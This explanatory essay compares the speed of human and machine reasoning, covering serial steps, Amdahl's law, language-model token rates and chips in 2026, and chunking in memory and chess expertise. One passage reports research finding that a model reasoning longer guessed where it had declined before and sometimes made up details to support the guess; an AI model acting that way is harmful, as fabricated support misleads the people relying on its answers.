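# Speed or Shortcuts: What Limits Machine Reasoning Compared with Human Reasoning

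## The question and the quantities it turns on

How long a person or a machine takes to reason to an answer depends on two quantities, the number of steps and the time each step takes. A step is one operation that must finish before the next can begin. It might be a neuron (a nerve cell) firing in a brain, a chess program evaluating one position, or a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, writing one short piece of text. Neurons are very slow compared with computers, but people can still recognise a friend or understand a sentence in about a second.

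Researchers have drawn different conclusions from that contrast about why machines still reason worse than people in some areas. Some think machines cannot take enough steps per second. Others think people manage on slow neurons by skipping most of the steps, and that machines fall short where they cannot do the same. The disagreement matters for forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), because faster chips and better shortcuts come from different kinds of work and may not arrive together.

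### The speed view and the shortcut view

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for the speed view in the 1970s, when chess programs played at a good amateur level but computer vision could barely tell whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. He blamed the hardware. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times slower. He cut this gap roughly tenfold because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. He argued that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed but the machines were too weak to run them, so researchers were looking for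 methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. He compared this to designing the perfect aeroplane before anyone had a decent engine: "With enough power anything will fly." Twenty years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers' machines do.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) give a more careful version in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that progress on many important problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, requires more steps in sequence, not just more processors working in parallel. They ask hardware designers for processors that finish each step sooner. Lie and Wang (2025), of the chip maker Cerebras, give the bluntest version in *The Cerebras Scaling Law*. They claim that faster chips make models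 more intelligent because they fit more reasoning into the same wait. Cerebras sells fast chips, so this claim is better read as a position than as a finding.

The shortcut view starts from how slowly neurons fire. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Cached Thoughts* (2007) describes the "hundred-step rule" of neuroscience: since most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second and none much above 200, any theory of a mental operation can use only about 100 neural spikes in sequence. A programmer with processors this slow would store results and look them up wherever possible, and Yudkowsky guesses that most human thinking consists of such lookups. The rule limits how many steps a quick judgement can contain, but a hundred billion neurons working at once could still do a great deal of fresh computation within 100 steps.

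*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives a better-developed case. A person has one brain of fixed capacity and cannot add processors when a problem gets hard, so people break problems into subgoals and reuse partial solutions. One example is the Rubik's cube. The shortest solution from any scramble takes at most 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure, and a machine has to store them in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They use a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences, with subgoals such as finishing one side first, and the method fits in a short booklet. Psychologists have studied two such devices closely: chunks, which pack several items or operations into one unit of memory, and heuristics, which are rules that save work by ignoring some of the information or options.

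Griffiths's argument supports only the part of the shortcut view that concerns people. He does not think that machines need human shortcuts to be intelligent. He writes that a system with enough computation can plan all the way to its final goal without subgoals, and he takes the alien look of some computer play in the board game Go as a sign of this. The claim that machines do worse *because* they lack shortcuts needs separate evidence.

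### Steps, and the time each one takes

For any solver, thinking time is the number of serial steps multiplied by the time per step:

T = N × t

Suppose a machine takes a million steps of one microsecond each, and a person takes 50 steps of 20 milliseconds each. Both finish in one second, the machine because its time per step, t, is small and the person because the number of steps, N, is small. A person using the machine's method would need about five and a half hours, while a machine using the person's method would finish in 50 microseconds.

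In the formula, N and t depend on what counts as a step. A neural spike and a token of text from a language model involve very different amounts of work, so comparing only the step counts of a brain and a machine means little. Different kinds of steps are also easy to confuse. For example, the human method for solving a Rubik's cube takes more turns, but finding those turns takes far less computation.

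The other caution is that N counts only serial steps, which have to be done one after another. Parallel steps, which a solver can do at the same time, add to the total work but not to the wait. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku, in which a player fills a grid with the digits 1 to 9. In an easy puzzle the player can fill many blanks independently, so helpers would speed things up, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors help only with the stack because the hard puzzle has greater serial depth. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before.

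"Speed" has two meanings here. Latency is the time one step takes, and throughput is the total work done per second across all parallel work. A chip that generates text for hundreds of users at once can have very high throughput without shortening any one user's wait. Engineers trade one against the other. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* (2026), Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says the company's new chip can run at low latency for users who care about response time, or shift towards throughput to reduce cost.

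Speed can mean throughput or latency, and its advocates do not all mean the same one. Moravec's figures concern throughput. By his numbers, the PDP-10 spent about 160 microseconds on each point of the image, much less than the interval between two spikes of even a fast neuron, but it was slower than the eye because it handled the points one by one. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* also recommends throughput as the better measure for comparing AI and human cognition, and warns against comparing a chip's clock rate with a neuron's firing rate. Liu and colleagues object to lumping all computation into one total, because that hides whether the steps ran in parallel or in sequence. Their concern is serial depth, and only lower latency, the t in T = N × t, lets a machine finish a deep chain of steps sooner.

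### How a language model produces an answer

Most current debate about machine reasoning concerns large language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through all the layers of a neural network, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. This run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each possible next token. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass.

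Reading a question and writing an answer use the hardware differently. A chip can process all of the question's tokens together because the whole question is available from the start, but it has to produce the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For each token it writes, the chip has to load all of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, from memory. This loading largely determines how fast the model writes. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* (December 2026) describes an Amazon system that uses different chips for reading and writing. Amazon's new chip for writing keeps its memory on the chip itself, so the weights have a shorter distance to travel.

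A forward pass always runs through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. To take more serial steps on a hard question, the model has to write more tokens before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its intermediate reasoning written out. Large models then wrote out similar reasoning themselves, called a chain of thought. With eight examples, Google's PaLM model reached the best accuracy reported at the time on a standard set of mathematical word problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of chain of thought to the added serial steps. Each token adds a forward pass that can build on what the model has already written.

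Developers have since trained this habit into models. According to a 2025 IEEE Spectrum article, the model produces chains of thought, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, strengthens those that lead to the best final answers. The resulting reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked to. The reward requires an answer that a program can check, so most of this training has used mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Michael Saxon, a researcher quoted in the article, says that reasoning models therefore tend to treat every question as complicated. In his group's experiment, reasoning models used far more tokens on deliberately easy tasks than ordinary language models did, and some got worse results because of it.

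The time a model takes to answer, T, is the number of tokens it writes, N, times the time per token, t. A model that writes 3,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes 30 seconds. A chip ten times as fast would bring that down to three seconds, and so would a model that needed only 300 tokens to reach the same answer.

### Finding the bottleneck

Speed and shortcuts both contribute to every answer, so it makes more sense to ask which one is the bottleneck than which one is responsible for the result. We can test this by improving one factor, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much the result improves. If a tenfold faster chip changes almost nothing, the time per step was not the bottleneck.

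When the result of interest is time, Amdahl's law gives the answer in advance. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, state its modern form. If a share f of the original running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run programs, needs an hour to fix a software fault. It spends 48 minutes writing tokens and 12 minutes waiting for tests to run, so f is 0.8. A chip that writes tokens ten times faster cuts the 48 minutes to 4.8. The job then takes 16.8 minutes, an overall speed-up of about 3.6. Testing becomes the bottleneck, taking about 70% of the time instead of 20%. Even an infinitely fast chip would leave the 12 minutes of testing, which limits the speed-up to 5. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − f).

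Amdahl's law is usually applied to processors. Amdahl (1967) made the argument, without an equation, against colleagues who wanted to build computers out of many processors working together. He noted that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on managing data, which looked inherently sequential. He thought programmers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so parallel machinery would make computers at most five to seven times as fast. In Hill and Marty's figures, even a program that is 99% parallel runs only 72 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and 91 times as fast on 1,024.

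The gain in the formula need not come from hardware. If the agent found a way to write the same repair in a tenth of the tokens, f and s would be the same and the job would again take 16.8 minutes. A shortcut can save as much time as faster hardware, but it may leave out something that mattered and give a wrong answer. Faster hardware gives the same answer as before because it runs the same computation.

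### Finishing sooner, solving more, and not knowing

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a fixed task can be finished, but the dispute about reasoning is mostly about whether a solver can get answers right that it used to get wrong. Extra speed makes that possible only if something was cutting the reasoning short and the additional steps are useful. Lie and Wang's argument depends on such a cut-off. They point out that users and real-time applications tolerate only a short delay, so developers fall back on models that reason less, and a faster chip lifts the restriction. Without a deadline, the slow chip would reach the same answer as the fast one, only later.

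Sometimes neither factor is the bottleneck. The birthday of an obscure person, for example, cannot be derived, so a solver who doesn't know it won't find it by reasoning for longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to search or any other outside source, and varied how long the models reasoned. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that when a fact cannot be inferred from the question, further computation by a fixed model only reworks what it learned in training and cannot add information about the right answer.

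Longer reasoning can also increase errors. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by over 15% as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, 95% of the new errors on that set were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned briefly. When it reasoned longer, it guessed instead, and sometimes made up details to support the guess.

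The exceptions in the same study illustrate the bottleneck test. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6% in accuracy on that set when their allowance rose from 256 to 1,024 thinking tokens, because at the lower setting they often ran out before they had finished reasoning. Doubling the higher allowance brought no further improvement, because beyond about a thousand tokens the models were limited by missing facts rather than too few reasoning steps.

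## How fast a brain and an AI model take one step

People often compare the speed of brains and computers by dividing a processor's clock rate by the rate at which neurons fire. By this measure, the machine is about ten million times faster. When a language model is timed against a fast typist, it is closer to twenty times faster, and in spoken conversation it has often been slower than the person. Neither the clock rate nor the firing rate is a good guide to t, the time one step of reasoning takes.

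### What a brain can do in a second

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire even less often than most, averaging a few spikes a second according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). But a neuron that fires only three times a second may still respond within milliseconds of receiving a signal, and this response time limits how many neurons can act one after another in a given time.

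Signals also take time to travel. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, while a wire carries them at more than half the speed of light, over a million times faster. A commenter on Ege Erdil's essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives 13 metres a second for the optic nerve, so a signal takes about 3.5 milliseconds to travel its 45 millimetres. In the same commenter's example of a quick reaction, which takes 300 milliseconds from event to movement, the command takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the limb, leaving a little under 200 for everything in between. That is enough time for nearly 200 neurons to act in sequence if each takes one millisecond, as the commenter assumes, but for fewer than 20 if each takes ten.

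In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed the hundred-step rule. If a complex judgement takes a second and each neuron needs about ten milliseconds to respond, the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. The standard AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, took far more steps than that, so the rule counted against them as models of human thought.

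Yudkowsky takes the rule as a sign that most human thinking is lookup. In *Cached Thoughts*, he adds that lookup suits neurons because they are good at recognition, association and completing patterns. He applies the point to whole societies too. Nobody could work out what a hunter-gatherer tribe knows from scratch in one lifetime, so people adopt each other's conclusions and seldom check them. He gives the example of a man who removed a chimney by knocking out the fireplace, letting the bricks drop one level and repeating, a method his neighbour had once mentioned. It went badly, and Yudkowsky thinks the man would probably have seen the flaw if he had questioned the idea.

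People do reuse conclusions in this way, but the hundred-step rule does not prove that they have to. In lecture notes on the original argument, the philosopher Ron Mallon makes two objections that also apply to Yudkowsky's version. First, the number of steps depends on how much each one contains. Clicking "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer, which has to print every letter. Second, a symbolic program can also do many things at once, so slow neurons rule out neither such programs nor fresh computation in the brain.

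A language model's forward pass fits a lot of computation into a short chain of steps. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which combines a large grid of stored numbers with the incoming ones. Erdil counts about 200 of these multiplications in sequence, only twice the hundred-step limit, yet the whole pass takes between 10^11 and 10^12 arithmetic operations, or roughly a billion per step. Because training fixed the stored numbers in advance, a forward pass is partly lookup and partly fresh computation. The same is true of the brain, and in both cases we can't tell the proportions from the number of steps.

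### Ten bits per second

Another way to measure human speed is to ignore the neurons and count what a person produces. Zheng and Meister count it in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Their first example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character, given the ones before it, carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

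2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Zheng and Meister argue that finger speed isn't what limits the typist, using the example of blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In one record solve, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so taking in one of them requires 65 bits, which works out to 11.8 bits a second. That is almost the same as the typist's rate, even though the fingers do very little during inspection. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that the rates of perception, movement and speech all seem to match.

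The senses take in far more information than the roughly 10 bits a second a person produces. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. With input rounded to 10^9 bits a second and output to 10, the ratio is 10^8, which Zheng and Meister consider unexplained. They add that even a single cortical neuron, at its usual few spikes a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person.

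The figure of 10 bits a second is a loose average. Zheng and Meister's list ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, with reading and speech near the upper end. That spread is small beside a ratio of 10^8. A more important limitation is that the figure counts only the choices that matter to the task. Zheng and Meister treat small differences in the force and timing of a keystroke as noise, but the brain still has to control the typist's fingers and posture, so its total output is higher than 10 bits a second.

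The figure has a bigger problem as a measure of reasoning speed, because it measures only the output and not the work needed to produce it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 possible moves produces five bits in 600 seconds, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but the player's brain has not slowed down a thousandfold. The measure is fairer for copying or dictation, where there is little to work out. A language model that writes 20 words a second produces about 100 bits a second by the formula used for the typist, ten times the typist's rate.

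### Why a chip's clock rate misleads

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, completes about a billion clock cycles a second, while synapses, the junctions between neurons, fire at most about 100 times a second. Dividing the two rates gives the estimate that the chip is ten million times faster. A more cautious estimate, in which the chip needs 1,000 cycles to do the work of one neural spike, still makes it 10,000 times faster.

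Erdil, writing in 2024, objected that nothing useful happens in one tick. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next level takes 200 to 350. Once other delays are added, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One that uses most of the chip's capacity takes at least 100 microseconds. A large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to follow one another, so one token takes

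100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds

At that rate the model writes at most 50 tokens a second for each user, however many users the chip serves at once.

The 100-microsecond figure depends on keeping the chip busy. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same chain would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. But most of the chip's arithmetic units would then sit idle, and the chip would have to read the model's weights from memory much faster than an ordinary GPU does. Erdil's 50 tokens a second is therefore a limit on running large models economically on the hardware of the time, though silicon can go faster.

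Erdil uses an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A language model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations for a forward pass, which produces one token, so at that rate a brain has enough capacity to run a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that the models of 2024 do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that a chip's operations per second are available to its user, whereas the brain's figure is an estimate of its internal activity. No one can run a language model in their head, even at one token a second. The estimate also describes the computation needed to simulate the brain, and a process that uses less might produce the same thoughts. Erdil replied that the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computation they use, and that the amount needed today matters even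 if someone later finds a more efficient method.

The same reader calculated that 50 tokens a second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least 100 times what a programmer writes, but acknowledged that models at the time produced mostly boilerplate. Erdil replied that quality has to count too. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but he would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task that takes real thought. This definition makes speed hard to separate from quality. Another commenter more usefully suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both the person and the machine can do, and estimated that by this standard the models of 2024 worked at 10 to 100 times human speed.

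A third argument was about what engineers could build. One commenter, who works on AI chips, imagined giving every connection in a network its own multiplier so that the hardware would run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, a leading AI chip of the time. Erdil doubted it would work, because a chip with 10^15 multipliers would be more than a kilometre across and the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300,000 ticks a second. The commenter proposed spreading the work over thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but agreed that slower, shared hardware is more profitable.

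### Token speeds in late 2026

Almost three years later, ordinary customers still get frontier models at about the speed Erdil calculated. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reports 45 to 49 tokens a second on its page *GPT-6 Astra* for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Chips have improved a great deal since then, so developers have presumably used the gains to run more capable models and serve more people at once.

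Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting increases N, the number of tokens, but hardly changes t, the time per token. The answer begins after about 3 seconds at the lowest setting and after 200 at the highest, where the model first writes a much longer chain of thought. At the measured speeds, these delays correspond to about 150 and 9,000 tokens.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a lower-latency service, still in limited preview, that runs an OpenAI frontier model at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the speed of the standard service, which must therefore run at about 54. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras, which makes the chips, says in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that the extra speed does not reduce quality. The 750 and 14× figures come from the companies themselves.

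Smaller models run much faster, especially on chips that keep the weights beside the arithmetic units. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that one such system, the Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. Each of its chips holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model with 31 billion weights needs around 62 of them. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured the system at four times the speed of the next-fastest public service for the same model. The real lead may be smaller, because the test sent one request at a time to a private machine, while the public services were sharing theirs among many customers.

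Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, go further with a chip built around a single small model architecture. They work at Exstill, the start-up that designed the chip. Exstill has not yet manufactured it, so its speed is an estimate from detailed circuit simulations. For comparison, they measured an NVIDIA B300 GPU running a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It took 2.15 milliseconds per token, of which moving data from memory took only about 0.45 milliseconds. Most of the rest was fixed overhead from software and general-purpose hardware, which would remain even with a smaller model. When sixteen users shared the GPU, its total output rose more than fivefold, but each user waited three times as long for a token.

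| System | Parameters | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard service | undisclosed | 45–49 | about 21 ms | independent measurement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | undisclosed | up to 750 | 1.3 ms | makers' figure |
| Groq 3 LPX | 2 trillion | about 400 | 2.5 ms | maker's projection |
| Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 3,431 | 0.29 ms | independent measurement, one request at a time |
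| NVIDIA B300 | 1.7 billion | about 450 | 2.15 ms | measured by Exstill |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 17,000 | 0.06 ms | maker's figure |
| Exstill design | 1.7 billion | 19,921 | 0.05 ms | simulated |

Taalas's HC1 chip has one model, including its weights, built into the silicon. A new model needs a new chip, which Taalas expects to take about two months. The company stores the weights at low precision to fit the model on the chip, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that this makes the model about as good as one with 1.7 billion parameters. They are competitors of Taalas, so their estimate deserves some caution, but it suggests that achieving a high token rate can make the model worse.

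AI models could still get much faster. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen guesses that a programming task that took 1.5 seconds on fast Cerebras chips could be done in about 10 milliseconds. He lists ten ways to save time. Some, such as running the hardware at higher clock speeds or building the weights into the chip, would shorten each step. Others, such as pruning the chain of thought or training the model to do without most of it, would reduce the number of steps. He assumes that all these gains can be combined, which nobody has shown.

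### The same work in different units

The machine's lead depends on the work. The table assumes an ordinary model that produces 50 tokens a second, which Erdil converts to about 20 words a second, and a writer who finishes 2,000 words a day.

| Work | Person | Machine | Machine's speed relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two ten-digit numbers | about 200 seconds on paper | about a nanosecond | over 10^10 |
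| A day's writing | 2,000 words | 1.7 million words | about 860 |
| Typing | 1 word a second | 20 words a second | 20 |
| Replying in conversation | 0.1–0.2 seconds | 0.5–1 second | 0.1–0.4 |

A person and a processor take very different numbers of steps to do the multiplication. On paper, it takes 100 single-digit products and about as many additions, so a person doing one operation a second needs more than three minutes. A processor has a circuit that does the whole multiplication in a few clock cycles. A language model has no such circuit for choosing a word. It has to carry out at least 10^11 arithmetic operations for every token, which uses up most of the hardware's speed advantage.

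The machine's lead over a human writer is larger in daily output than in typing speed, partly because the machine runs all night. The writer also spends most of the day not typing, since a day's 2,000 words would take only 33 minutes at one word a second. The comparison counts every word the machine can produce and assumes that those words are worth as much as the writer's.

According to *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by a researcher at the robot maker 1X, people in conversation can switch between speaking and listening five to ten times a second, while the voice models of 2025 took half a second to a second to reply after the user had finished. Some small text models now respond faster. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Tiny Aya Global as taking 0.19 seconds to start its answer and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large reasoning model, as taking 145 seconds.

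One of Erdil's commenters noted that a machine with faster steps can use a method that needs more of them, and reasoning models use their speed this way. A fast typist who already knows what to say would need 300 seconds to write a 300-word answer. GPT-6 Astra at its lowest effort would finish in about 18 seconds, some sixteen times faster. At its highest effort it would need about 217 seconds, most of them before the first word of the answer, and would be only 1.4 times faster than the typist. The typist's 300 seconds don't include the thinking done beforehand, which could have taken days on a hard question.

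## Chunking: how practice turns many steps into one

People do much of their thinking through practice, often years before the question comes up. A child adding 6 and 7 may count up from 6 in seven steps, while an adult remembers 13. In the formula T = N × t, practice has reduced N, the number of steps, but left t, the time per step, roughly the same because it has done little to the speed of the adult's neurons. The remembered sum is a chunk. Psychologists first studied chunks in experiments on short-term memory, then in chess players, and later wrote computer models of how people acquire them.

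### A limit counted in chunks

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and it has little room. In *The Magical Number Seven*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) asked whether the limit applies to the amount of information or to the number of items. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the seven or so digits that people can repeat back add up to about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so if information were the limit, people could repeat only two or three such words. In an experiment Miller describes, they managed about five. He concluded that working memory holds a roughly fixed number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

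A person can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. Most people can repeat about nine binary digits after hearing them once, so this string of 18 is too long:

101000100111001110

The binary string 101000100111001110 has 18 digits. Split into threes, it becomes 101 000 100 111 001 110. There are only eight possible groups of three, so each can have a name from 0 to 7, and the string becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6. Miller called this recoding. Six digits fit easily in short-term memory, and anyone who knows the code can turn them back into the original 18.

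Recoding takes effort, and it helps fully only when it has become automatic. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith taught several such codes to 20 people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. They all remembered longer strings afterwards, but the gain was smaller than Miller and Smith expected. Miller thought this was because someone still translating one group of digits misses part of the next. Smith then drilled himself for much longer and could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake.

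Later researchers put the limit lower than seven. Nelson Cowan estimated it at four chunks, give or take one, when experimenters minimise grouping and help from long-term memory, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*. Four chunks can still hold a lot. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, twelve digits that form only four chunks for someone who recognises each group.

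The limit depends on the task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes two experiments by Chen and Cowan. When they stopped people from silently rehearsing a list, people recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. But when people could rehearse and had to recall the words in exact order, four familiar pairs were about as hard as eight separate words, presumably because every word takes time to rehearse. The limit also depends on the material, since people can hold four or five colours in mind but only one or two shaded cubes.

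### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did but remembered positions far better. He showed players a position from a real game for five seconds or less, then asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters put about 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, and players below master level did much worse.

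In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with one master, one strong amateur and one beginner. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces over random squares, all three players recalled fewer pieces than the beginner had from real games, and the master had no advantage. If the master's lead had come from a better memory in general, some of it should have remained.

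Their master scored lower than de Groot's, probably because some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. With nine calmer positions, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%. The master recognised the games behind four of these nine, each within a second, but recalled those four positions hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%). So the advantage came from patterns smaller than a whole game.

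Chase and Simon timed the pauses between placing pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players copying a board in plain view seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they had taken in at the same glance, so in the memory test, Chase and Simon treated a longer pause as the start of a new chunk. They proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, while the chunk's contents stay in long-term memory. A master with room for five labels could rebuild a board of more than 20 pieces if each label stood for four or five pieces.

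Three players are a small sample, and later experiments changed the result for random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group did better than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. The advantage on random boards is small, about one piece for every 400 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, compared with about five pieces on real positions.

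This result supports the idea of chunks. A random board contains a few familiar patterns of two or three pieces by chance, and a player who has stored more patterns recognises more of them. The result is harder to explain if masters remember positions through general descriptions, such as the type of opening, because a random board has no opening to describe.

In another experiment, Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, tested 20 players on a computer with viewing times from one second to a minute. Their fitted curves give these scores after a single second:

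| Players | Pieces correct, real positions | Pieces correct, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 71% | 19% |
| Experts (the level below master) | 34% | 15% |
| Class A (strong amateurs) | 25% | 9% |

In one second, masters took in about as much of a real position as experts did in ten. At short viewing times the groups recalled similar numbers of chunks, but the stronger players' chunks were larger. After one second of viewing, the largest chunks held four or five pieces for Class A players and nine or ten for experts. Masters usually recalled three or four chunks, in line with Cowan's estimate. Chase and Simon had sometimes counted seven or more, but Gobet and Simon attribute the higher counts to the use of a physical board. A hand holds only about six pieces, so a player who paused to pick up more seemed to be starting a new chunk.

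Estimates of how many chunks a master has stored vary widely. The usual figure, which goes back to Chase and Simon's theory, is 50,000. Gobet and Simon ran one of their simulations with 300,000.

Chase and Simon argue that the patterns a master uses to remember positions also help with choosing moves, because they bring to mind good moves that a beginner would have to work out. Eye tracking gives this some support. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which players looked for White's best move. Within their first five fixations (the brief stops between eye movements), experts looked at the important pieces more often than intermediate players did. Recognition therefore helps determine what a player thinks about, though the eye movements don't show how much calculation is left to do.

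### How a program learns a chunk

Gobet and Simon's computer model, CHREST, simulates a chess player's memory. It looks at one square at a time and sorts the pieces within two squares of it through a discrimination network, which is a branching series of tests. Each test checks which piece comes next and on which square, and the result selects a branch. If the branches lead to a familiar pattern, CHREST puts a pointer to it in short-term memory, which holds up to three pointers. If they don't, the program can add a new branch, which takes eight seconds of simulated time, or add detail to an existing chunk, which takes two.

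Frequently encountered chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and open slots for details that vary from game to game. In one of Gobet and Simon's examples, the core holds 13 pieces and the slots hold five more, including a white king and a black knight. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, so the five extra pieces take 1.25 seconds, whereas growing five new branches would take 40 seconds. Gobet and Simon added templates because the original theory predicted too little recall. In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), they report that experts shown up to five boards in a row recalled more pieces than a few small chunks could account for.

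CHREST models how people recognise a pattern. Soar and ACT-R are more general programs that also model how people carry out a task, using rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, puts one such action at about 50 milliseconds when the programs model human behaviour. That allows about 20 actions per second, each long enough for several neurons to respond in sequence. Both programs learn to work faster by merging actions, so they need fewer of them, but each action still takes about 50 milliseconds.

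Soar learns when it gets stuck. If no rule applies, or if several do and it can't choose between them, it sets up a subgoal and works on the problem with other rules. It then combines the rules that led to a result into a single new rule. The next time the situation arises, the new rule applies immediately, so Soar doesn't get stuck. One new rule can replace any number of steps. Soar can use it after a single experience, whereas people learn more gradually. Laird reports that to match human learning closely, researchers had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

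ACT-R merges two rules that fire one after the other. It gives the merged rule a low priority at first, so the old pair stays in use until the program has learned the new rule many times. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation*, illustrate the process with the sum 1 + 2 + 3. Before practice, ACT-R takes five steps:

1. A rule asks memory for the sum of 1 and 2.
2. Memory returns 3.
3. Another rule asks memory for the sum of 3 and 3.
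4. Memory returns 6.
5. A final rule gives 6 as the answer.

With practice, ACT-R merges the rules in steps 1 and 3 into a new rule: if the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, look up the sum of 3 and that number in memory. The program no longer has to look up 1 + 2. It can then merge this rule with the final one into a rule that needs no memory lookup: if the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, answer 6.

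| Stage of practice | Rules fired | Facts retrieved from memory | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any merging | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| After the first merger | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After the second merger | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule takes 50 milliseconds, so replacing three rules with one cuts the time spent on rules from 150 milliseconds to 50. The program also skips two retrievals, which Taatgen and Lee describe as very slow.

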